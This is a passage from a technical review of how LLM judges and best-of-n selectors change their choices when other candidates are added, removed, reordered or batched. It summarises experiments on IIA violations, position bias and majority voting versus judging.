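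Duplicates can also distort a selector during training, through the comparisons a reward model is trained on. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that developers can often merge exact copies before training, but that near-duplicates are harder to handle. The standard training method ranks answers by average win rate, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding near-duplicates can change the rewards it learns. In their case study, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and also played annotators with different tastes. Descriptions about romance earned the highest average reward at first, but descriptions about art did after the researchers added near-duplicates to the training data. With a corrected method, which gives an answer less weight the more closely other answers resemble it, the average rewards stayed roughly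 the same when near-duplicates were added. A reward model trained in the standard way may therefore pass every removal test at selection time and still have scores that depend on how often similar answers appeared in its training data.

### Adding one option to a two-way choice

Rajput and colleagues tested how added options affect Jev, the hosted model that returns a probability for each option on a list. They registered their hypotheses and fixed the materials and analysis code before taking measurements. They made 299,463 calls, using 1,000 messages to a bank, 1,000 requests to a digital assistant and 500 news articles. For each text, A was the correct label and B was the strongest wrong label.

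The team then added one of five kinds of label: one from a different subject area, a random one from the same set, one similar to A, one similar to B, or a paraphrase of B. They controlled for order and subtracted run-to-run noise as before. The table gives the root-mean-square shift in the log-odds between A and B, an average in which shifts in opposite directions don't cancel out. It also gives the average signed shift, where a positive number favours A. Both shift columns cover only contested texts, while the last two columns cover all the bank messages.

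| Added label | Root-mean-square shift in nats, bank / assistant | Average shift towards A | Probability it received | Top choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different subject | 0.20 / 0.23 | +0.05 | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Random, same set | 0.20 / 0.21 | +0.03 | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| Similar to A | 0.31 / 0.26 | +0.01 | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Similar to B | 0.32 / 0.24 | +0.10 | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of B | 0.52 / 0.43 | +0.36 | 10.4% | 14.7% |

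All ten root-mean-square shifts were larger than noise could explain. Repeating a call changed about 1% of top choices, while adding the paraphrase changed 14.7% overall and 31% on contested bank messages. These changes probably include switches from B to its paraphrase, which would not change the answer's meaning.

Rajput and colleagues conclude that Jev shows a similarity effect and not an attraction effect, because a label similar to B took probability from B, whereas attraction would have helped B. The evidence for similarity is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because only the label similar to B had the expected effect. A label similar to A should have hurt A, but it had no detectable effect when listed last and shifted the odds towards A by 0.10 nats when listed first. Unrelated labels also favoured A slightly, so some of that shift may reflect a general tendency to favour A. The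 evidence against attraction is also limited, because a classic decoy has to be inferior in every respect, and a similar label isn't necessarily.

Position made a clearer difference for the paraphrase. Listing it first instead of last increased the average shift from 0.36 to 0.57 nats. The effect of the same near-duplicate would therefore vary in a best-of-n system that orders its candidates randomly.

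### A paraphrase of the wrong answer

Adding the paraphrase directly tested Luce's axiom against elimination by aspects. Luce's axiom predicted that A's probability would fall to about 49%, and elimination by aspects predicted no change. Averaged over 547 contested texts from the bank and assistant sets, the probability Jev gave A fell from 65.6% to 64.0%, close to the prediction of elimination by aspects.

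However, B and its paraphrase did not split their share equally. B kept 23.6% and the paraphrase got 12.4%, although the paraphrase scored higher than B in about a quarter of the texts. The log-odds of A against B rose by 0.365 nats, a little over half of the 0.69 nats that elimination by aspects predicts, so the result lies between the two theories. Adding the paraphrase hardly changed how often the model picked each meaning, but the change in the odds between A and B was the largest violation of IIA in the experiment.

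Two smaller models behave differently from Jev. One of them, Kev-4B, scores each option separately and then converts the scores to probabilities. Its log odds between A and B shifted by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats whatever the team added, so it satisfies IIA almost perfectly. But it has the red bus problem, because adding the paraphrase reduced the log odds of A against B and the paraphrase combined by 0.56 nats, close to the 0.69 nats that Luce's model predicts. That reduction was only 0.11 nats for Jev, which breaks IIA but mostly avoids the red bus problem.

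The other comparison model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, had all the options in its prompt, like a listwise judge. One added option shifted its odds by 0.70 to 1.10 nats, far more than it shifted Jev's. The paraphrase also lowered A's odds against the combined pair by 0.43 nats, so the model didn't discount the duplicate even with the whole list in its prompt. The model had no instruction tuning and chose correctly on only 55% of the contested texts with two options, so a stronger listwise judge might do much better.

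### From two options to 255

Next, the team kept A and B at the top of the list and kept adding labels below them, so each longer list contained the shorter ones. The table gives the root-mean-square shift from the two-option list, in nats.

| Number of options | Labels from other subjects | Labels mostly from the same set |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
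| 64 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 |

Each doubling of the list made the shift larger, with no sign of levelling off. A shift of one nat can lower a probability of 70% to 46% or raise it to 86%. Best-of-n menus usually have four to ten candidates, and at those sizes the shifts were about 0.25 to 0.4 nats.

Accuracy changed much less than the odds did. On all 1,000 texts in this test, it was about 85% with two options. When most of the added labels came from the same set, it was still about 85% with 64 options and fell to 84% with 255. Labels from other subjects reduced it to 81%. With 255 options, those unrelated labels received only 7% of the probability in total, yet they shifted the odds against the correct label by an average of 0.31 nats. A long list of obviously wrong options can therefore distort the comparison between the plausible ones even if the model almost never picks an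 obviously wrong one.

### Asking about each option separately

The team also replaced the single choice with a yes/no question about each option. The ratio between the "yes" probabilities for A and B then shifted by no more than 0.02 nats, whichever options the researchers added, up to a total of 128. But picking the option with the highest "yes" probability was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than the single choice on the same lists. With 128 options, its accuracy was 69%, compared with 85% for the single choice. Ties can't explain this gap, because they occurred in only 3.9% of calls.

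The loss is specific to Jev's yes/no questions and doesn't apply to all methods that score options separately. Kev-4B also scores them separately, and with two options it was correct on 74.7% of the contested texts, compared with 72.9% for Jev's ordinary choice. But with 255 options from mixed subjects, Kev-4B fell to 57.8% and Jev to 62.7%. When scores are fixed, each extra wrong option adds another chance that a wrong option will score highest, and the scorer can't use the rest of the list to correct the error.

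The team asked the yes/no questions for all the options in one call, and asking them in separate calls made no difference beyond noise. In another test, the team added up to 128 unrelated questions to the call containing the choice between A and B, and the average probability of A changed by less than 0.06 percentage points. Jev's dependence on other options therefore comes from listing them as alternatives in one question, not from the extra text in the call.

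### Nested option sets in an open model

Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, repeated the test on Laya, an open model with the same kind of input and output as Jev. They used both the released version and one they had trained further. For each text, they shuffled the wrong options once and added them one at a time, so a twelve-option question contained eleven smaller ones. They tracked the log-odds between the correct option and the first wrong option on the shuffled list.

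Those log-odds rose in favour of the correct option with every doubling of the list, whereas IIA would keep them constant. Measured on the model's raw scores, the rise per doubling was 0.24 to 0.54 nats for the released version and 0.80 to 2.07 nats for the retrained one. The retrained version divides its raw scores by five before it computes probabilities, so a user would see its log-odds shift by 0.16 to 0.41 nats per doubling. The wrong option in each pair was chosen at random, whereas Rajput's team used the strongest rival. The correct option usually beat the random one easily, and shifts between such unequal options seldom change the pick.

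Khan and colleagues did not control how similar the added options were to the existing ones, so the similarity effect is only a possible explanation. The direction of the shift also differs from Jev's with long lists of unrelated labels, where the odds moved against the correct answer.

They also tested whether pairwise answers can reproduce the full choice. If IIA holds, the probability of the correct option g on the full list M is

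P(g, M) = 1 / (1 + Σ r(x)), with the sum running over every wrong option x,

where r(x) is the odds of x against g when only those two are on offer. For example, if g beats each of three rivals 80% of the time, each r(x) is 0.25 and g should get 57% on the full list. In the experiment, the probabilities computed this way missed the measured ones by 9 to 23 percentage points on average.

The pairwise answers predicted accuracy much better. The share of lists on which the correct option won every pairwise question was within 4.7 percentage points of the model's accuracy on the full lists. But on individual lists, the two methods agreed only 78% to 94% of the time on whether the correct option won, depending on the model and the set of options. In 22% to 38% of the errors on full lists, the correct option had won every pairwise question.

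Laya's accuracy fell in a regular way as the number of options grew. With K options that are equally hard to reject, IIA implies that the odds of a correct choice are inversely proportional to K − 1. Khan and colleagues found that the odds fell more slowly, in proportion to 1/(K − 1)^c, with c between 0.68 and 0.88. If accuracy with two options is 95%, a c of 0.75 predicts 82% with eight options, whereas a c of 1 predicts 73%. A c below 1 could occur without a violation of IIA, because some options are easier to reject than others. The formula's predictions were accurate to within about a percentage point for lists of up to 24 options, but were off by 5 to 11 points for longer lists drawn from a mixture of 35 labels.

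### From class labels to rival answers

Both studies used class labels, such as "refund" or "password", rather than rival answers to a prompt. A label is a few words long, while an answer can run to hundreds and contain its own reasoning and errors. Each text also had only one correct label, so a longer list could only add wrong options. A larger best-of-n menu may include a correct answer that a smaller one lacked, so the fall in accuracy on long lists is weak evidence about how many candidates to sample. The findings about odds are more relevant because they show that options with almost no chance of winning can still affect the choice between the leading options. But neither study measured the size of this effect with full answers.

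Rajput and colleagues advise users to remove near-duplicate options. An engineer could do the same with sampled answers by merging those whose similarity exceeds a threshold, but merging can itself introduce menu dependence. Suppose the threshold is 0.90, and A and B have a similarity of 0.85, so both stay on the menu. If the system merges through chains of similar pairs, a new candidate with a similarity of 0.92 to each would link all three into one group. Only one of the three would then reach the selector, so whether A and B compete would depend on a third candidate. Merging only exact copies avoids this problem but leaves near-duplicates, which are much more common than exact copies in long answers.

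## Judging several responses in one prompt

When one prompt contains several full answers, the judge's verdict on each can depend on the text of the others, the verdicts it has already written, and the answer's position in the list. Researchers have measured all three effects, though mostly with unrelated texts rather than competing answers.

### How the other texts enter a verdict

A language model computes each new token from all the text before it. Suppose a prompt lists k texts, together called x, and asks for a verdict y on each. The model writes the verdicts in order, so the probability of its whole output is

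p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

When a model judges k responses in one prompt, its verdict on the third can depend on all k texts and on its first two verdicts. It can also depend on the third response's position, because a model may process the same words differently in another part of the prompt. If the judge comments on each candidate before choosing, its comments on the first become part of the input for its comments on the second. A judge that answers only with a candidate's number has no earlier verdicts to draw on.

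One candidate can affect how the judge represents another even before the judge writes anything. Most current models process a prompt from left to right, so their internal representation of candidate 3 draws on candidates 1 and 2 but not on candidate 4. Candidate 4 can affect the comparison only once the judge starts to write.

Scoring each candidate in its own prompt rules out all of these routes, but it prevents the judge from comparing the answers directly, which can make its picks worse. In Landesberg's test with two answers per prompt, switching from separate grades to direct comparison raised the share of the possible improvement that the judge captured from 21.1% to 61.2%. Rajput and colleagues found a similar trade-off with class labels, where separate questions kept the odds stable but made the choices less accurate.

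Direct comparison, however, can give too much weight to differences in style. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, instructed a model to rewrite the losing answer of a pair to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts. Four open-weight judges then reversed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers directly, and in about 9% when they scored them separately.

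### The same items in different batches

In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested how much a verdict depends on the rest of the prompt. They studied batching, which saves money by having a model grade many items at once. The model had three tasks of 2,000 items each: rating the harmfulness of social-media comments, grading students' short answers to science questions, and predicting a review's star rating from its text.

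Five open-weight models with four to nine billion parameters graded every item alone and in batches of 25. Xie and Alanwar randomly divided the same 2,000 items into batches three times, so each item appeared with three different sets of other items. The models always wrote the most probable token, which removed sampling noise. A cutoff then turned each verdict into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a student's answer was fully correct.

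In one example, a model graded a student's correct answer as correct when the answer was alone in the prompt and when it was in one of three batches, but as only partly correct in the other two. The model's verdict within a batch stayed the same when Xie and Alanwar renamed the item labels or reworded the instruction.

The table gives the range across the five models. The last column shows the largest change from renaming the labels, rewording the instruction or running the prompts one at a time.

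| Task | Decisions changed by a new random batch | Largest change from a trivial edit or rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments | 13.0–16.2% | 4.4–6.5% |
| Student answers | 10.7–21.7% | 4.2–8.4% |
| Star ratings | 2.9–3.9% | 1.3–2.2% |

Star ratings changed least because they were easy for the models and few reviews were close to the cutoff. On the two harder tasks, four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed 6–15% of their decisions, so the problem was smaller in larger models but still present. Even with only five items per prompt, which is within the usual range for best-of-n, 9–16% of the original five models' decisions differed from those they made when judging each item alone.

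Batching hardly changed overall accuracy, which Xie and Alanwar measured as the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive item, such as a hateful comment, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. On the two harder tasks, this probability changed by between −0.033 and +0.010.

The two results are compatible for the same reason as with GenSelect's steady accuracy across group sizes: different errors can add up to the same total. If a share e₁ of the decisions is wrong in one set of batches, a share e₂ is wrong in another, and a share e₁₂ is wrong in both, then the share of decisions that differ is

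F = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂.

With 25% errors each time, F is zero if the model makes the same errors twice and 50% if it never repeats one.

These rates don't apply directly to best-of-n selection, because the items in a batch were unrelated rather than rival answers to one prompt. For the student answers and the reviews, the prompt also told the model to judge each item on its own, so any dependence on the neighbouring items was an error. A listwise judge, by contrast, is told to compare the candidates. Rival answers could influence one another more than unrelated texts do, but the experiment does not measure that.

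### Separating the neighbours from their order

A new random batch changes three things for an item: its slot (its place in the list), its membership (which other items share the prompt), and the order of those other items. Only the effect of membership corresponds to menu dependence. Xie and Alanwar separated the three effects by changing some of these things while holding the others fixed. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3-8B, on harmful comments.

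| Change to the batch | Order of neighbours | Slot | Membership | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neighbours | new | same | same | 9.3% |
| Reorder the whole batch | new | new | same | 12.8% |
| Bring in new neighbours | new | same | new | 13.0% |
| Form a new random batch | new | new | new | 14.9% |

Reordering the whole batch while keeping the same members changes 12.8% of decisions. Forming a new batch also changes the members, and raises the share to 14.9%. Membership alone therefore accounts for 2.1 points, or about 14% of the changed decisions. When everything except the slot changes, the share is 13.0%, so the slot alone accounts for 1.9 points, or about an eighth. Most of the rest comes from the order of the neighbours.

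Xie and Alanwar also estimated these shares for the scores behind the decisions. They assumed that each item has an underlying score and that the model outputs yes when the score passes a cutoff. The dissimilarity D between two sets of batches is 1 minus the correlation between the items' scores in them. In the most precise runs, where the models graded every batch in nine orders, membership accounted for 0.11 to 0.22 of D.

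If rival answers behaved the same way, most of a listwise judge's instability would come from the order of the candidates. An engineer who replaced a candidate and reshuffled the list at the same time would then mostly measure order effects and might mistake them for menu dependence. But in those runs, which items were included still had an effect for every combination of model and task.

### Why small shifts in scores change many decisions

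If the rest of the prompt shifts a typical score by an amount d, only items within about d of the cutoff can change sides. The number of changed decisions therefore grows in proportion to d. The dissimilarity D grows in proportion to d², because it measures variance. Under Xie and Alanwar's assumption that scores follow a normal distribution, the share of changed decisions for small D is approximately

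F ≈ (√(2D) / π) × e^(−h²/2),

where h is the distance of the cutoff from the average score, in standard deviations. If the cutoff is at the average, a D of only 0.01 changes 4.5% of the decisions, and a D of 0.10 changes about 14%. The loss of accuracy, by contrast, is proportional to D itself. Dividing D by a hundred would make the accuracy loss a hundred times smaller but the number of changed decisions only ten times smaller.

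For best-of-n selection, the corresponding cutoff is a tie between the top two candidates. Close scores are probably common when one model writes all the candidates, so a judge could often switch between two good answers with little change in the average quality of its picks.

The square root also explains why averaging is slow to stabilise decisions. When Xie and Alanwar took a majority vote over nine orders of each batch, 52–60% of the changes between batches remained. Membership does not account for all of these, because under their model nine votes would still leave 42–45% of the changes if membership had no effect. But membership does set the lower limit, since reordering a batch never changes which items are in it. They estimate that even unlimited reordering would leave 4.5–8.9% of the items with different decisions in two different batches.

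Voting over different batches removes that limit, but it doesn't reproduce the verdicts from judging each item alone. The majority of fifteen random batches still disagreed with those verdicts on 8.4–17.8% of the items, compared with 10.9–19.8% for one batch. Batching therefore shifts some verdicts consistently as well as making them more variable. The single-item verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate, since in four of the ten combinations of model and task, the batch majority matched the human label on more than half of the disputed items.

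### Editing the texts and the earlier verdicts

Xie and Alanwar tested how neighbours affect a verdict by stopping the model just before it wrote its verdict on a target item. They then edited either the neighbours' texts or the verdicts the model had already written, and measured the new probabilities for the target's verdict. They tested 200 targets per task, each both in the middle and at the end of a batch. The ranges below are for harmful comments and student answers.

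| Edit | Target decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts taken from another batch | 7–23% |
| Neighbours' texts taken from another batch | 9–26% |
| Both taken from the same other batch | 9–22% |
| The model's own earlier verdicts shuffled | 5–19% |
| Earlier verdicts lowered by one level | 8–54% |
| Neighbours' texts replaced by dashes | 12–41% |

Both the texts and the earlier verdicts affect the model's decisions, but their effects don't add up. In seven of the ten combinations of model and task, changing both together altered fewer decisions than changing either one alone. This is probably because changing only one leaves verdicts that don't fit the texts, and the mismatch itself alters some decisions. The first two rows may therefore overstate how much each contributes in an ordinary prompt.

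Results from unedited prompts provide some evidence that earlier verdicts affect later ones. When an item was listed first, so that the model wrote its verdict before any other, reordering its neighbours changed only 4.0% of decisions. In the other slots that Xie and Alanwar tested, the same reordering changed 9.9–11.8%. This difference could also arise because the first item has no text before it.

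A best-of-n judge that returns only the number of its choice writes no earlier verdicts, which removes one source of dependence. Reasoning judges discuss the candidates in turn, so their comments on an obvious error in an early candidate could affect how strictly they treat the next one. The batching experiment does not show whether such comments would make a judge stricter or more lenient when the candidates are rival answers.

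### Replacing the third of three rival answers

Tripathi and colleagues ran a test that closely matches the boiler example. They had two versions of Llama 3 rank three answers at a time from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with several model-written answers to each prompt. One menu contained A, B and C, and the other A, B and D. The researchers counted a reversal whenever the judge ranked A above B on one menu and B above A on the other. A and B kept the same positions on both menus, and the answer that changed came either before or after them.

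| Judge | Reversals, replaced answer last | Reversals, replaced answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

The larger judge reversed less often, and both reversed more often when the replaced answer came first. The left-to-right processing described earlier may explain this effect of order. When the replaced answer comes last, the judge processes the texts of A and B identically on both menus, and the third answer can affect only the ranking that follows. When it comes first, the judge has already read a different text on each menu before it processes A and B.

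The test's main weakness is that Tripathi and colleagues don't report how often the judge reverses a pair when it sees the same menu twice. If the judge samples its rankings and puts A above B with probability p on every menu, two independent rankings disagree about their order with probability 2p(1 − p). A judge with p = 0.94 would reverse the pair about 11% of the time without any menu dependence. Chance alone is a less convincing explanation for the difference between the two columns, since the judge would have to be noisier in one layout than in the other.

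A reversal also doesn't always change the pick. If C and D each rank first on their menus, the order of A and B below them doesn't affect which response the user gets. The rates measure changes in preference, so a best-of-n system that delivers only the winner could change its answer less often.

The test in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* used newer judges and better controls. Eight inexpensive models answered 200 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Four judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, read two or three of the answers and replied with the letter of the best one. The test compared menus that shared two answers, A and B, and differed only in the third. The third answer came either from a sibling of the model that wrote A, such as another version or size, or from an unrelated model of similar strength. Each answer appeared once in every position.

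The log-odds of picking B over A were 0.10 nats higher (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16) when the menu included the sibling's answer. This is the similarity effect, because the sibling's answer took picks mainly from A. The shift is small and would turn an even split into about 52.5% for B and 47.5% for A.

That figure pools the choices over all 200 prompts, and pooled choices can violate IIA even if the choices on each prompt satisfy it, as can also happen when populations are pooled. Suppose A has strength 3 and B has strength 1 on half the prompts, and the reverse is true on the other half. If the third candidate is an unrelated answer with strength 2 on every prompt, A and B each get a third of the picks. If it is instead a sibling of A that is as strong as A on every prompt, the judge picks B 37% of the time and A 31%, although the odds between A and B are unchanged on each prompt. B comes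 out ahead because the sibling takes the most picks on the prompts where A is strongest.

When the researchers compared odds within each prompt, the shift fell to 0.03 nats, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 still showed a clear shift of 0.12 nats each, but the other two judges did not. So a similar third answer can affect the odds between two fixed answers, but this is not a general finding for current judges.

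The third answer can matter often even when its average effect is small, because shifts in opposite directions on different prompts cancel out, as many did for Jev. The judges here saw each menu only three times, once per order, which is too few to measure the odds on a single prompt.

### Early options on long lists

Adding candidates also changes how much position matters, and it can lower accuracy. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) had language models pick the one correct option from sets of different sizes, in tasks such as finding the relevant document or the right diagnosis. On 1,000 document questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 95.3% with five options to 62.2% with 160, while that of Qwen3-30B fell only from 99.3% to 91.2%. GPT-5.4's accuracy on diagnoses fell from 98.5% with five options to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640.

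Prompt length can't explain most of this. When Lin and colleagues added 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text to the document questions without adding options, Llama's accuracy rose by 1.5 points. On diagnoses, the same padding lowered its accuracy by 8.5 points, so length may matter more there.

As the lists grew longer, the models chose early options more often. With 160 possible diagnoses, 81% of Llama's choices and 46% of Qwen3-30B's came from the first fifth of the list, although the correct answers were spread evenly. The pattern persisted when the options were numbered in reverse, so the models were favouring early positions rather than low numbers.

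In another test with 80 options, Lin and colleagues identified the wrong option that Llama scored highest when the correct one was missing. They then inserted the correct option at different points in the list. The later it appeared, the more often Llama stayed with that wrong option. If a listwise selector behaved the same way, a good candidate's chances would depend on both the number and the quality of the candidates before it.

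But early options don't always benefit from their position. In preliminary tests for *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), two judges ranked sets of responses shown in random order. For humour, one judge ranked the first response it read last 67% of the time, and the other did so 39% of the time. With five responses, chance would give 20%. In another setting, the first judge did so only 4% of the time, so the size and direction of a position effect may not carry over from one task to another.

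Best-of-n menus are usually far shorter than the lists on which early options dominated most. Lin and colleagues also used documents, diagnoses and labels as options rather than candidate responses, and each list had exactly one correct choice, as in the tests on class labels. Their results suggest caution about putting very large pools into a single prompt, but they are weak evidence about a menu of eight.

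### Direct evidence from best-of-n pools

Researchers have run judges on many real sampled pools, but for other purposes. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) had a judge rank the anonymous sampled rationales in each pool in a single call, across 67,163 pools from 15,336 questions. It measured how often the judge ranked a correct rationale above a wrong one from the same pool.

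The judge was less reliable on questions that the generator seldom answered correctly, even when every pool had two correct and six wrong candidates. The proportion of correct answers in the pool therefore could not explain the difference. The researchers attribute it partly to the candidates themselves, because correct and wrong rationales are harder to tell apart on those questions. The results compare different questions, using a measure that combines all the pairs in a pool, so they cannot show whether a particular pair changes order when the other candidates change.

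No published study appears to take several answers sampled from one model, remove or replace a losing answer, and record whether a current selector changes its preference among the rest. Tripathi and colleagues ran a similar test with competing answers, but they used older judges and did not report how often rankings differed when the same menu was ranked again. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* used newer judges and balanced the order of the answers, but each answer on a menu came from a different model. The batching study most carefully separated the effect of which items were present from the effect of their order, but its items were not competing with one another.

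Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing methods. They would apply the boiler test to stored samples from a single generator, with the controls for order and noise that Rajput and colleagues used on class labels.

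## When the other candidates should influence the choice

If researchers ran the boiler test on stored samples and found a reversal, they would still have to decide whether it was a mistake. The argument that it was a mistake has two premises. First, an answer's quality depends only on its text and the prompt, so A is as good next to D as it is next to E. Second, a selector should pick the best answer on the menu. If both are true, removing a losing answer should never change the winner, because the best of four answers is also the best of any three that include it.

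The reasoning is valid, so anyone who defends a reversal has to dispute a premise. One objection to the first premise is that the right choice in some tasks depends on what else is on the menu. An objection to the second is that a selector can't observe quality, so it can only pick the answer its evidence favours, and that evidence may include the other candidates.

### Tasks in which the menu defines the right choice

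Choosing the tool with the median fee is one such case. Li and colleagues paired it with an odd-one-out task, where the right tool is the one whose function no other tool shares. If two tools translate Japanese into English and one merges PDF files, the PDF tool is right. If a second PDF tool replaces one of the translators, the remaining translator is right.

In both tasks, each test is a pair of menus that share two tools, and the right choice is one of these tools in the first menu and the other in the second. A selector that scores each tool separately ranks those two the same way in both menus, so it must choose wrongly in at least one of them.

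Li and colleagues trained several versions of a two-billion-parameter model. When half the training examples came from these two tasks, a version with the whole list in its prompt got both menus right in 99% of pairs, and in 81% when the numbers, functions and wording were new. Versions that scored tools separately never got both right. Without this training, the version with the whole list got both right in only 3% of familiar pairs and 7% of new ones, so access to the list was not enough on its own.

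There was no such divide on ordinary tasks. The table gives the accuracy of the best separate version and the best joint version, after general training, when choosing among several candidates.

| Decision (benchmark) | Separate scoring | Joint scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Tool for a scenario (MetaTool) | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Tool among similar tools (MetaTool) | 74.8% | 76.7% |
| Function to call (BFCL) | 91.1% | 93.4% |
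| Web page element, up to 16 options (Mind2Web) | 23.2% | 26.3% |
| Web page element, up to 64 options (Mind2Web) | 16.4% | 15.3% |
| Action to take (Open-Jev) | 62.6% | 41.6% |
| Action to take (JevBench) | 75.5% | 74.5% |

The large gap on Open-Jev comes mostly from one video game in which the same action was right at nearly every step. The separate versions chose that action 89.5% of the time. The trained joint versions never chose it, probably because they had learned to favour certain answer letters or positions. The small leads for joint scoring may not come from comparing candidates either. Another version encoded each tool separately and let the encodings interact before scoring. On similar tools, where comparison should matter most, it scored only 0.1 points higher than a matched version without the interaction. These results come from one small model and a single training run per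 version, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence for either method.

Choosing among sampled answers is rarely like the median task. The median fee describes the tools that exist, whereas the candidates in best-of-n selection are just the answers that happened to be sampled, and the user never sees the rejected ones. An exception is a researcher who wants the model's most typical reply, because which reply is typical depends on the other samples.

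### The last apple and the diner's steak

Economists have older examples of sensible people who fail the removal test. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, discuss two from the economist Amartya Sen. In one, a party guest takes a pear from a tray that holds several pears and one apple, but would take an apple if there were two, because taking the last fruit of its kind is rude. In the other, a woman accepts a new acquaintance's invitation to coffee instead of going home, but goes home when he adds that she could also smoke marijuana with him. The extra offer changes her opinion of him, and so of having coffee with him.

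Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a similar case in 1957. A diner who is offered steak or fish orders the fish. The waiter then remembers that the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails, and the diner switches to steak. In the diner's experience, only good restaurants serve those dishes, and the diner trusts a good restaurant to cook steak well.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate the guest, whose criterion depends on the menu, from the diner and the woman, who use the menu as information. We can't state the guest's rule without mentioning what else is on the tray. The diner wants a well-cooked meal whatever is on the menu, but has to judge the kitchen by what it offers.

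Someone who asks about a boiler is like the diner. They want good advice, so a third reply can matter only through the information it provides. Suppose E is a rambling reply that should not be picked, but it mentions that the manufacturer no longer makes parts for this boiler. If that is true, A's advice to repair is worse than it looked, and it is reasonable to switch from A to B.

Luce and Raiffa also imagined an arbitrator who considers how far each party falls short of the best result it could have had. Rescaling scores within a batch treats accuracy and clarity much like those parties. The arbitrator has a reason to consider shortfalls because people can be disappointed, but that reason doesn't apply to qualities of an answer.

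A defender of independence can reply that the guest's choices are consistent because taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that if every option's description includes the whole menu, no choices could violate independence. They instead treat an option as different on two menus only if it differs in a way that matters to the chooser. Someone has to decide what matters, which fits Sen's broader argument in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. The removal test therefore can't show whether a reversal it finds was a mistake.

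Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, tried to avoid the need for such outside knowledge by counting how many fixed rankings it takes to explain a set of choices. The fewer rankings a rule needs, the more convincing the explanation. The diner needs two, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. Any rule that picks one option from each menu drawn from N options needs at most N − 1 rankings, and most rules need that many when N is large. But choosing the median, a simple and sensible rule, also needs nearly that many, so the count is a poor test of whether a selector's reversals are reasonable.

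### Agreement among samples

Suppose two sampled solutions to a mathematics problem give the answers 12 and 15. After reading both, a judge is sure that one of them is right and thinks 12 is more likely, by 60% to 40%. A third sample then also answers 15. If the model gives the right answer half the time and this particular wrong answer a fifth of the time, the new sample is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as likely if 15 is right as it is if 12 is right. By Bayes' rule, the odds of 15 against 12 become

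(0.4/0.6) × 2.5 = 1.67,

so 15 is now the better choice, with a probability of 62.5%. If the third sample had answered 20, and the model were equally likely to do that whichever answer is right, the judge should still pick 12. The judge should therefore reverse its choice between the first two solutions when a different third solution replaces the old one, even if the third is too badly written to deliver.

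This calculation treats the samples as independent, but they all come from one model, which can make the same error repeatedly. Suppose that if 12 is right, there is a 20% chance that the question contains a trap that leads the model to answer 15 half the time. Without the trap, it would answer 15 an eighth of the time. The first extra sample is as informative as before, because the overall chance of answering 15 if 12 is right is still 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.2. Further samples add much less, because the same trap may have affected them all.

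| Extra samples that answer 15 | Probability that 15 is right, independent errors | Probability that 15 is right, possible trap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 81% | 73% |
| 3 | 91% | 76% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 77% |

If the judge had started 90% sure of 12, three independent witnesses would be enough to change its choice, but with the possible trap, no number of witnesses would change it.

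Shared errors are common in practice. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026), a four-billion-parameter model made new attempts at competition problems on which four of its earlier samples were all wrong, without those samples in the prompt. When a new attempt was wrong, its answer matched one of those four 37% of the time on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and 51% of the time on a second contest. Answers in the first contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers chosen at random would match less than 1% of the time. Agreement among samples is still evidence that an answer is correct, but it is much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

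### Voting against judging

A majority vote uses only the agreement among candidates, while a judge can assess their reasoning. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* compared the two on 81,390 stored pools of eight candidates, drawn from 16,278 multiple-choice questions. The judge ranked the eight explanations but was not given the candidates' chosen options. The vote was right 63.8% of the time, and the judge's first choice was right 69.0% of the time.

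The better method depended on how often the generator was right. The judge beat the vote by 6.0 percentage points on questions where fewer than an eighth of the samples were correct, and by 7.9 points where the share was between an eighth and five eighths. Above that, the vote won by 3.2 points. An outnumbered correct answer can win only if the method considers more than popularity, and the judge also reads the explanations. When most samples are correct, picking a single favourite discards good evidence. The judge's overall lead also shrank as the pool grew, from 13.5 points with two candidates to zero with sixteen.

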